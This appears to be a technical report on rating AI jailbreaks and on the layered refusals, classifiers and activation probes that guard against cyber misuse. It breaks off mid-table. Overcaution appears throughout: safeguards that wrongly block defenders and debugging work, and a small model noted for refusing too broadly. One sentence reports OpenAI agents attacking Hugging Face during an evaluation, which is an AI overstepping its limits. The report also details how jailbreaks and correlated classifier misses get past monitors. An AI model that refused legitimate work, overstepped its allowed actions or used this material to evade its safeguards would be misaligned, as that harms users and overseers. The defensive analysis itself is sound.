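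The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components. Capability gain and capability scope describe its severity. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe likelihood, or how easily someone could find and use it.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attack capability similar to that of the model without safeguards |
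| Capability scope | One specific action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated categories of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending on computation, elevated access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

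The final rating, from low to critical, is based on the sum of the severity and likelihood scores. Tom's Hardware describes capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't be rated serious just for being broad and easy. Without that limit, it could score 9 of the 12 points.

Tom's Hardware illustrates a score of zero with an attack that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell this as a service, so a jailbroken model that does the same gives an attacker nothing they couldn't already buy. The score would rise if the model produced a more effective attack than those for sale. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless. Developers should still handle it under their ordinary policies and security practices.

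Tom's Hardware found the two scales strikingly similar and noted that Anthropic was a founding member of the Forum, but the publication had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the framework. The most important difference is how assessors decide on the top score for capability gain. Anthropic's assessors must judge whether the output would help experts and how bad the consequences could be, whereas the Forum's compare the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, which is close to measuring capability retention. OpenAI's best jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol preserved about 99% of the model's normal score, so it would qualify for a 3 if no other available tool matched Sol.

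The condition about other tools is essential because a complete jailbreak of a weak model gives an attacker everything the unsafeguarded model can do, which may still be less than other tools offer. When it is less, the jailbreak fits the descriptions of both a 3 and a 0. The Forum's treatment of useless jailbreaks suggests that it should be rated 0.

The scales also differ in how they account for secrecy. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique can score zero for discoverability just because a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. On the Forum's scale, a zero depends on how much money, access or infrastructure it takes to find the technique. If a tester easily finds a jailbreak and tells only the developer, Anthropic's draft could give it a zero even though someone else might soon find it. The Forum's scale would give it a higher score, which seems more realistic.

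### Scoring a universal agentic jailbreak

In a hypothetical case, testers with grey-box access spend a day finding a jailbreak of a model with the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, then report it privately. The jailbreak lets the model search for unknown vulnerabilities and build exploits over hundreds of steps, and it also gets the model to write malware. Tests with blocking switched off show almost no loss of ability. A user with some prompting experience must set up the task and restart it occasionally, but doesn't have to guide each step. No other widely available model can do the same work.

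| Component | Score | Reason | Where another assessor might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | The jailbroken model performs about as well as it does without safeguards, and better than other tools | 2, if short tests hid a loss of ability on longer tasks |
| Capability scope | 3 | Finding vulnerabilities and writing malware are separate categories | 2, if the malware is crude enough to count as a side effect |
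| Ease of deployment | 2 | The model does most of the work, but a novice couldn't set it up | 1 or 3, depending on how often the user must step in |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | The testers had elevated access | 1, if an outsider could find it with more time |

The jailbreak scores 6 of 6 for severity and 2 of 6 for likelihood, a total of 8 of 12. If someone published the technique, ease of discovery would rise to 3 and the total to 11. If that person also wrote a program that handled the setup and restarts, the total would reach 12. A developer with such a report should treat 8 as the current rating and expect it to rise quickly if the technique leaks.

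The zero for discovery looks too low. The developer gave the testers elevated access so they could search thoroughly, and the jailbreak may not have required it. The Forum's wording suits techniques that cannot work without special access. If assessors also apply it to any technique that testers found with special access, nearly everything UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 would score zero, even though determined outsiders might find some of the same jailbreaks more slowly. Assessors could avoid this by asking testers to repeat the attack through the ordinary product and estimate how long it would have taken to find there.

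### How far assessors can disagree

The last column of the table lists reasonable doubts about one set of facts. Depending on whether an assessor always chooses the lower or the higher option, the same jailbreak scores 5 or 10 points. An assessor who arrives at 5 might schedule a fix for the next update, while one who arrives at 10 calls in the emergency team immediately.

Disagreement between assessors matters more on a scale where each level is several times as serious as the last. If each level meant five times the risk, two assessors who differed by two levels would disagree about the risk by a factor of 25, even though both had made small, defensible judgements. Before anyone uses either scale to decide on a recall, several people should independently score the same written cases to show how much their ratings vary.

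The choice of axes affects the result as well. 0DIN, which collects reports of security flaws in AI systems, offers an earlier formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it can be adapted to + 0.30 × average quality of output)

In 0DIN's example, a technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models. It works on two of three subjects, with an average output quality of 80%, and scores 6.95. A second technique that worked perfectly on all three subjects but affected only one of those ten models would score 6.65, even if that model were the only one that could break into a hardened browser. The formula is useful for showing how widely a technique spreads across the industry, but it has no term for what the affected model can do. Anthropic and the Forum put the model's capabilities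 first, which suits cybersecurity better because the danger differs so much between models.

### Lessons from software flaws

The security industry already uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, and both jailbreak scales resemble it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar system because nobody will eliminate them. It cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much they unlock, so someone still has to rank them.

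CVSS gave vendors, security teams and regulators a common way to describe how severe a flaw is, but many organisations used its scores to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. Attackers may ignore a severe flaw and widely exploit a moderate one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA eventually replaced federal deadlines based on CVSS scores with a decision method that also considers the circumstances. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

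Nobody has an EPSS for jailbreaks, and building one would be difficult. Attackers who exploit a software flaw leave traces on the victim's machines, but most evidence of a jailbreak stays with the model's developer, and the victim sees only the resulting attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, but no component of either scale directly measures whether attackers are using the technique now. Anthropic does consider active use when deciding how to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak in active use to devastate power grids or banking systems, and it promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms such a case.

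Resilient Cyber also complains that the draft ignores where a model is running. A jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. This matters for businesses that deploy AI agents, because an outsider could make an agent act against the business that runs it. It matters less for the threat that led to the Fable 5 suspension, where attackers would use their own accounts and tools. For them, it matters more whether the jailbreak works in a product that lets the model run code for hours or only in a chat window.

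### When the baseline moves

Both scales compare a jailbroken model with the tools that attackers already have. This comparison keeps developers from spending time on jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new, but it causes problems as models improve.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI cheaply jailbroke two models. If assessors count such models as tools available to attackers, one company's weak safeguards lower the rating of similar jailbreaks in every other company's models. That may describe an attacker's options accurately, but it could become circular in the same way as Anthropic's rule about vulnerability finding.

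Rating jailbreaks by capability gain can also miss gradual progress. Suppose companies take turns releasing models, each 10% more capable at cyberattacks than the best one before it. A jailbreak of each new model takes attackers only slightly beyond what they had, so it never scores highly for capability gain. After 20 releases, though, attackers have almost seven times the original capability. To catch this, assessors could also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026.

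The baseline also makes a rating depend on evidence that is expensive to collect. Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with other models quickly because the Amazon report named specific flaws. For a model that might find unknown flaws in a browser, a fair comparison would require running several other models on the same code for days. Until someone does this, any claim that other models can find the same flaws is a guess.

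### Who should do the rating

The developer usually has the best evidence about its own model, including the full records of the attack and a version without safeguards. It also has the most to lose from a high rating. A score of zero for capability gain can end the whole assessment, so a developer can avoid a high rating by arguing for that one score. Anthropic's rule that nobody may lower the summed level doesn't prevent this, because it applies after the developer has chosen the scores.

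Those who report jailbreaks also have incentives. A researcher may want a larger bounty or more attention, and a company may gain if a competitor's model is withdrawn. In the Fable 5 case, the original report came from a company that invests in Anthropic and sells AI services. Anthropic provided the main technical comparison and gave the report to the outside reviewer. The public was therefore left without an independent rating, though none of this shows that anyone was wrong or dishonest.

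Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will struggle to gain trust. It proposes moving the work to an organisation with broader membership, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guides to software security. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS, so he isn't neutral about who should run the scale. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the move would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

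Who assigns the scores matters more than who owns the scale. A government institute such as CAISI could take the developer's evidence, run the comparison with other models itself and publish a rating with its reasons. The institute would still face political pressure, and the officials who ordered the suspension belonged to the same government as CAISI. But if each component had a written score, the parties would at least have to say where they disagreed.

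### Narrow techniques with severe output

A scale that adds up scores works least well for a single narrow jailbreak. Suppose a technique works on only one program but gets the model to produce a reliable exploit for an unknown, wormable flaw in it. On the Forum's scale, it might score 3 for capability gain, 0 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 4. The universal jailbreak in the earlier example scored twice as high, yet the narrow one could do more harm in the short term. The special role of capability gain may keep the narrow jailbreak's final rating from falling too far, and Anthropic's assessors could raise its level because of the exploit the model produced.

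That discretion is necessary, but it makes the rating depend partly on luck. The assessor sees severe output only if someone happened to try the technique on a program with a severe flaw. Another tester might have tried the same technique on well-written code, found nothing and received a low rating.

It helps to rate the software flaw and the jailbreak separately. The flaw has its own CVSS score and needs a patch from the software's maintainers, while the jailbreak needs a fix from the AI developer. Once users install the patch, an exploit for that flaw loses most of its value, but attackers may still be able to use the jailbreak to produce a similar exploit for the program's next version. If the developer lowers the jailbreak's rating as soon as the patch is out, the jailbreak may still work for an attacker who finds a second flaw.

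## Refusing and blocking individual requests

A universal jailbreak has to get past several safeguards to be useful. The developer trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, and separate programs check the conversation and can block a response even if the model does not refuse.

### One request through the layers

When a user without special access asks GPT-5.6 Sol to search a company's remote-access software for flaws and combine them into a working attack, the first obstacle is the model itself. OpenAI trains its models to resist jailbreaks and not to produce cyber content that violates its policy. Since GPT-5.5, the training has also included simulated agentic tasks that teach a model to act safely as well as answer safely. An agent can do harm through a command it runs, even if its written reply looks harmless.

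If a jailbreak gets past the trained refusal, a monitoring system outside the model still checks the prompt and the response. It begins with a fast topical classifier, which checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity or OpenAI's other monitored area, biology and chemistry. The classifier doesn't distinguish attackers from defenders, so a request for an attack would trigger it, and a student's question about how websites store passwords probably would too.

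Flagged content then goes to a safety reasoner, a slower model that classifies the response using a threat taxonomy, OpenAI's list of misuse categories. The answer about passwords should match no dangerous category, so the student receives it. A chained exploit matches a category that the system blocks for anyone outside OpenAI's programme for verified users. Sending only flagged content to the slower model saves time and money, because most requests have nothing to do with either subject.

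A blocked user may still get an answer from a weaker model. OpenAI lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry the prompt on one, while Fable 5 automatically passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. This gives defenders some help and adds little risk, since an attacker could have asked the weaker model in the first place. This approach depends on the weaker model being safe enough for general release by itself.

Rerouting also makes a model harder to evaluate. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench test, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic notifies users when another model has answered, which helps honest users judge what they are reading but also lets attackers know that a classifier has caught their attempt.

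### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's classifiers derive from a design described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), in which one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the response. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and block. A model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each kind. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and applies known jailbreaks to them, and the classifiers are trained on the results. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

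Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a classifier-guarded prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. They had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports over an estimated 3,000-plus hours, but none got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed, but Anthropic traced the result to a software fault that kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it.

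Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version, designed to block information on chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It stopped 95% of automated jailbreak attempts that Anthropic had kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the human red-teamers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype and never attacked this later version.

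*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that two classes of attack, called reconstruction and output obfuscation, got past the older design. The attacks also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

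Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges a response together with its prompt, because some responses look harmless until one knows the question. It took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues had a smaller model screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to the larger model. The smaller model used about a third as much compute per exchange and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger model on everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced it further.

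The final version replaced the small screening model with a probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity and uses very little compute. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic.

| System | Red-teaming result | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | No report answered all ten questions | About 44% | Not stated |
| Later 2025 version | No human red-teaming; stopped 95% of new automated attempts | 0.38 points more than the model alone | 23.7% of the cost of running the model |
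| 2025 design, as rebuilt for comparison | 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 (baseline for the rows below) |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final 2026 version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In the last four rows, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version, and none found an attack that got answers to all eight.

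The saving in computing is better established than the gain in robustness. Testers found so few vulnerabilities that a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time even if the final version were no more robust than the rebuilt 2025 design. The testers' rewards and questions also changed between rounds. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

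Cunningham and colleagues' final version cuts false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) by about a third compared with their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design, though it refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. They also compare their final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a cut of almost nine-tenths, but those measurements come from different traffic and different constitutions, so the rebuilt version is the fairer baseline.

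All of these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction. Cybersecurity is probably harder for a classifier, because far more people have a legitimate reason to ask about exploits than about nerve agents.

### Why most blocks hit harmless requests

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate system blocks are harmless. In an example with assumed rather than measured rates, ten out of a million requests are harmful. A fast check flags 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. A slower check reads only the flagged requests, and blocks 85% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Together, the checks block about 8 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones.

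| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by users | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the fast check | 9.5 | About 20,000 |
| Blocked by the slower check | About 8 | About 1,000 |

The system catches about 81% of harmful requests and blocks only 0.1% of harmless ones, yet more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless because real attacks are so rare. A developer can't improve this much by tracking the number of blocks or the false-positive rate. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same system would block about 807 of them and still block about 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of its blocks would be correct.

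Two checks still work far better than the slower check alone, which would block 50,000 harmless requests to catch 8.5 harmful ones at a 5% false-positive rate. The two-stage system avoids 49,000 of those mistakes but misses, on average, less than half of one additional harmful request. The slower model also processes about 20,000 requests instead of a million. In practice, its false-positive rate might exceed 5%, because the harmless requests that the fast check flags are the ones that look most like attacks.

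A system that mistakenly blocks 0.1% of requests on average may block defenders far more often. If defenders send 10,000 of a million requests and receive all 1,000 mistaken blocks, the system refuses one in ten of their requests. Long tasks make this worse for defenders, just as they make jailbreaking harder for attackers, because each request is another chance to be blocked. If each request independently had a 10% chance of a mistaken block, an agent would complete a 30-request task without interruption only about 4% of the time.

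### The safety margin

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Anthropic sets this threshold so that Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely, though it knew the false positives would frustrate users.

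In the example above, suppose a stricter threshold raises the slower check's catch rate from 85% to 95% and its false-positive rate from 5% to 20%. The system now blocks about nine harmful requests instead of eight, and about 4,000 harmless requests instead of 1,000. Stopping one more harmful request therefore means blocking roughly 3,000 more harmless ones. That could be justified if the harmful request would have produced a wormable exploit, but might not be if it would have produced something a free scanner already finds.

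The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks, and Anthropic classifies Amazon's as minor. A technique that makes a request look slightly safer may get it past the threshold, but only into the margin. A wider margin offers much less protection against a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's fix after the Amazon report shows how stricter blocking can hinder defenders and other legitimate users. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This may affect programmers whose work has nothing to do with security. Anthropic lists debugging among the benign uses that its classifiers are not supposed to block.

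OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6. It estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models, and it acknowledges that this creates friction for legitimate users. The estimate doesn't show how much of the extra activity was actually harmful. For Astra, OpenAI warns that its safety systems, which also monitor for unauthorised actions by the model, may interrupt long-running agent tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

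Astra's default settings block a lot of defensive work. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model completed 7.4% of a set of cyber red-teaming tasks with the default settings and 76.9% with the looser settings for verified defenders. In these tasks, the model plays the attacker for a defender's benefit. The difference comes from the safeguards, because the underlying model had the skill for most of the tasks. OpenAI blocks much of this work on purpose, so not every block is a classifier mistake, but the blocks still hinder legitimate users.

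A biology test by the research organisation SecureBio is more useful for judging a threshold because it measures how often the same system fails to refuse harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. According to OpenAI, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

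Developers can release a model with a broad classifier and narrow it later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic released the model with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. The same method should help in cybersecurity where the classifier misidentifies the work, but it can't help where an attacker and a defender would send the same request.

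### Three percentages that measure different things

OpenAI's and Anthropic's best-known figures for their cyber safeguards aren't directly comparable, because they come from different parts of the system and different sets of tests.

| Figure | What it measures | Test cases | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | Share of high-risk activity that GPT-5.6's monitoring system flags | Hard cases from real traffic, internal investigations and synthetic data | The model's own refusals |
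| 91.5% for Astra, 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Share of jailbreak attempts that the model refuses | Fixed prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier models | Classifiers and all other production safeguards |
| Over 99% | Share of cases in which Fable 5's repaired classifier blocks the Amazon technique | One known technique | Every other technique |

The first figure is a recall rate, the share of cases a system should flag that it does flag. OpenAI built the test set to be difficult, with many borderline examples, so the monitor might catch a larger share of the blatant requests in ordinary use. It might catch a smaller share if attackers find methods that the set doesn't contain. OpenAI's monitor reached 94.8% recall in biology, but on different cases, so the gap doesn't prove that the monitor is worse at cybersecurity.

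The refusal figures are a sound comparison of the two models on the same jailbreak prompts. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so chance can't explain the difference. But a model's score depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Sol scored 98.1% for safe behaviour on a different cyber test, which used production data instead of this jailbreak set.

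A high refusal rate can also come from refusing too much, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model that OpenAI released on 22 September, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreak prompts, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate.

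Anthropic's figure of over 99% is the highest, but also the narrowest in scope. Like OpenAI's final result of zero on CyberGym, it shows only that a repair worked against a known attack, so it doesn't indicate how the classifier would do against a new one. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

Nobody measured how well a monitor like GPT-5.6's stops the attacks that Astra fails to refuse, so the figures for the two can't simply be combined. If Astra's refusals stop 91.5% of attacks and the monitor stops 80.6% of the rest, only about 1.6% should get through. The true share could be higher, because the attacks that Astra fails to refuse may also be the hardest for the monitor. A fair comparison between companies would send the same attacks, and the same harmless requests from working defenders, to each complete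 product and report both error rates.

### What one request can't reveal

Some requests are harmless individually but dangerous in sequence. An agent repairing a program and an agent preparing to attack it may both read the code, reproduce a crash and investigate the cause. OpenAI's monitor scans the messages in a conversation, which gives it some of the context. But to catch work spread over several conversations or accounts, a developer has to look for patterns across them.

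The text of a request also doesn't show the sender's intent or whether they have permission to test the target system. If 99 penetration testers and one criminal send identical requests, a classifier can either block all 100 and wrongly refuse the testers, or allow all 100 and help the criminal, which may be much worse. More training data or a larger classifier won't help, because the requests are identical.

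Asking the user to explain doesn't solve the problem either, because a criminal can claim as easily as a tester that the client has agreed to the work. If the classifier accepts this claim, anyone who learns to make it can get through, but if it ignores the claim, explaining doesn't help honest testers. To do better, the developer needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity.

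### When the layers fail together

Several imperfect defenses can be strong together if they miss different attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested layered defenses on a random sample of their red-teamers' prompts. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. A classifier on the prompts reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding a second classifier on the responses reduced it to 0.5%.

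How much a second layer helps depends on how closely its misses match those of the first. If two layers miss shares *m₁* and *m₂* of attacks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = *m₁m₂* + *ρ*√(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*)*m₂*(1 − *m₂*))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), only 1% of attacks get past both. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 5.5%. If the layers always miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, the same as with one layer.

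OpenAI's figures suggest that misses are highly correlated within its cyber monitor. The monitor caught 74.9% of the test cases from the prompt and 79.8% from the model's response. If the misses were independent, about 5% of cases would have escaped both checks, but overall recall was 80.6%, so 19.4% did. Checking the prompt as well as the response therefore added less than one percentage point to recall. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.8 for cyber and about 0.4 for biology. These estimates assume that the overall figure counts a case as caught if either check flags it, which would explain why it is higher than the figure for each check alone.

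This result isn't surprising, because the prompt and response belong to one conversation and the same monitoring system reads both. It matters more whether trained refusals and the monitor fail together, and OpenAI gives no figures for that in cybersecurity. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks got past the GPT-5.6 safeguards as a whole, so at least some attacks could defeat every layer in place at the time.

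Training a model's refusals and its classifiers separately can make them less likely to miss the same attacks. If both learn from the same examples, they are likely to have the same gaps, and a jailbreak that exploits one of those gaps gets past both. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". It doesn't describe doing this for cybersecurity, where the argument applies equally.

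Layers can also differ in their inputs. Cunningham and colleagues compared several classifiers' judgements of red-teamers' attempts and found that a probe and a text classifier made more independent errors than two text classifiers did. Adding the probe to a text classifier improved robustness more than adding a second text classifier, although the probe needed almost no compute to run. The classifiers were trained on largely the same examples, so using different inputs can help even when the training data overlap. This evidence again concerns weapons of mass destruction, not cybersecurity.

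Training the layers completely separately would prevent the developer from training every layer on newly reported jailbreaks, though sharing those examples makes the layers more alike. The layers also follow the same policy, so if it mistakenly classes a dangerous activity as harmless, they will all allow it even if they were trained separately. A sensible compromise is to train every layer on confirmed attacks but have different teams write the rest of the examples, and then measure how often new attacks get past several layers at once.

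Even when the layers' misses show low correlation on a fixed test, the result can overstate the protection, because attackers keep changing a prompt until every layer misses it rather than choosing prompts at random. If only one prompt in 10,000 gets past independent layers, an automated search may still find it.

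## Pausing a response while it is being generated

A long response can help an attacker before it is finished, so developers also check it while the model is still writing. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues used a classifier that filtered text as it streamed out. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activity instead of its text. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the response until another check is complete. A false alarm briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it.

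### What an activation classifier reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer of the network. These activations carry information about what the text means and what is likely to come next. Researchers often call a classifier that reads activations a probe.

Developers train a probe on labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind trained one to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. They ran prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model and recorded the activations at a layer near the middle. They then adjusted the probe until its scores matched the labels as closely as possible, leaving the model unchanged.

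The simplest kind is a linear probe, which gives a prompt of *n* tokens a single score:

score = *σ*((*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) ÷ *n* + *b*)

Here *x*₁ is the list of activations for the first token, *w* is a list of weights learned in training, and *b* is a learned constant. The product *w*·*x* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold *τ*.

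Suppose a one-token prompt has two activations, 2 and 1 (real models have thousands per token), the weights are 1.5 and −1, and *b* is −1. The sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. This score raises an alarm if *τ* is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9.

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. A separate text classifier must process the whole conversation again, and Kramár and colleagues note that using a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

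Probes may also detect content that the text conceals. A text classifier can fail to decode an answer written in a cipher, but the model writing the answer probably has to represent its meaning internally. Kramár and colleagues cite research that found probes were a stronger defence against cipher attacks than language models were.

### The sequence in GPT-5.6

OpenAI describes four steps:

1. The activation classifier monitors the model's activity as it generates a response.
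2. If the pattern suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system stops streaming the response to the user.
3. A separate check decides whether the content is in fact harmful.
4. If it is, the system blocks generation. Otherwise, streaming resumes.

Suppose a model is writing a 1,000-token answer at 100 tokens per second, the alarm comes after 300 tokens, and the check takes two seconds. If the content is harmless, the user gets the full answer in 12 seconds instead of 10. If it is harmful, the user doesn't get the last 700 tokens but has already received the first 300. OpenAI's description of the pause doesn't mention removing text that has already reached the user.

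OpenAI uses the pause for what it calls higher-risk use cases and sends concerning conversations to the safety reasoner, the slower model that also judges flagged content during ordinary scans. The reasoner therefore appears to be the separate check. If so, a jailbreak that reliably fools the reasoner would get past both the ordinary scan and the pause.

OpenAI launched Sol and Terra with this system but not Luna, although it rated all three High in cybersecurity. Luna still had the ordinary scans of prompts and responses. OpenAI has since revised the online system card, with an addition dated 3 August, but still lists activation classifiers only for Sol and Terra.

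The same content produces different activations in Sol and Terra, so each model needs a classifier trained on its own activations. A developer can reuse the labelled examples for a new model, but has to run them through that model, train a new classifier and choose a new threshold.

### What changed for Astra and later models

Any activation classifier for GPT-6 Astra or a later model therefore had to be trained specifically for that model. It is unclear whether these models pause a response as Sol does.

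OpenAI's safety systems now also watch for unauthorised actions by the model itself. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, which convinced OpenAI not to rely on sandboxing alone. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

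These monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for mistakes and unsafe behaviour. Jailbreaks by users are a different problem, but a monitor that checks actions might also catch a jailbroken agent when it runs a harmful command.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still discusses real-time safeguards. Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), has a separate section on them.

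### Judging an unfinished response

A classifier that can interrupt a response must judge it before it is finished, but training examples usually have one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the classifier's score toward 50% throughout that paragraph, because one of the two examples is labelled harmful.

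At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving the most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe could then score the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty. Training heavily penalized a high score anywhere in a harmless response, because one false alarm could cut off the rest of the response.

They also averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one unusual token couldn't trigger an alarm by itself. In use, a running average serves the same purpose, and the system has to store only one number between tokens. Averaging reduces false alarms but can slightly delay correct ones.

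In Anthropic's system, the probe's score still counts after it triggers the second classifier. The final score is 55% the probe's raw score and 45% the classifier's. If positive scores meant harm, and the probe gave 2 while the classifier gave −1, the combined score would be 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.65, and the system would block a response that the classifier alone would have allowed. In OpenAI's sequence, the separate check makes the decision, so if it misses harmful content, the system releases the response.

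The probe alone did almost as well as a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers. It worked best when it read all of the model's layers, missing about 1.4% of attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers. The attacks concerned weapons of mass destruction, and Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens. A long agent run can easily exceed that length, and its content would look very different.

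### Google's tests on long prompts and disguised attacks

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on cybersecurity and on much longer prompts. Their long harmless examples averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. They made long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or within a similar body of code.

Averaging over all tokens fails badly on such prompts. Suppose each harmful token adds 9 to the sum and each harmless one subtracts 1. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, 200 of them harmful, averages 1, which would raise an alarm if the threshold were zero. A prompt of 900,000 tokens that includes the same 200 harmful ones averages about −1, almost the same as a completely harmless prompt.

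One remedy is to score short stretches of text separately and keep the highest score. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe does this with windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the most relevant tokens in each. The table compares this probe with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the text.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
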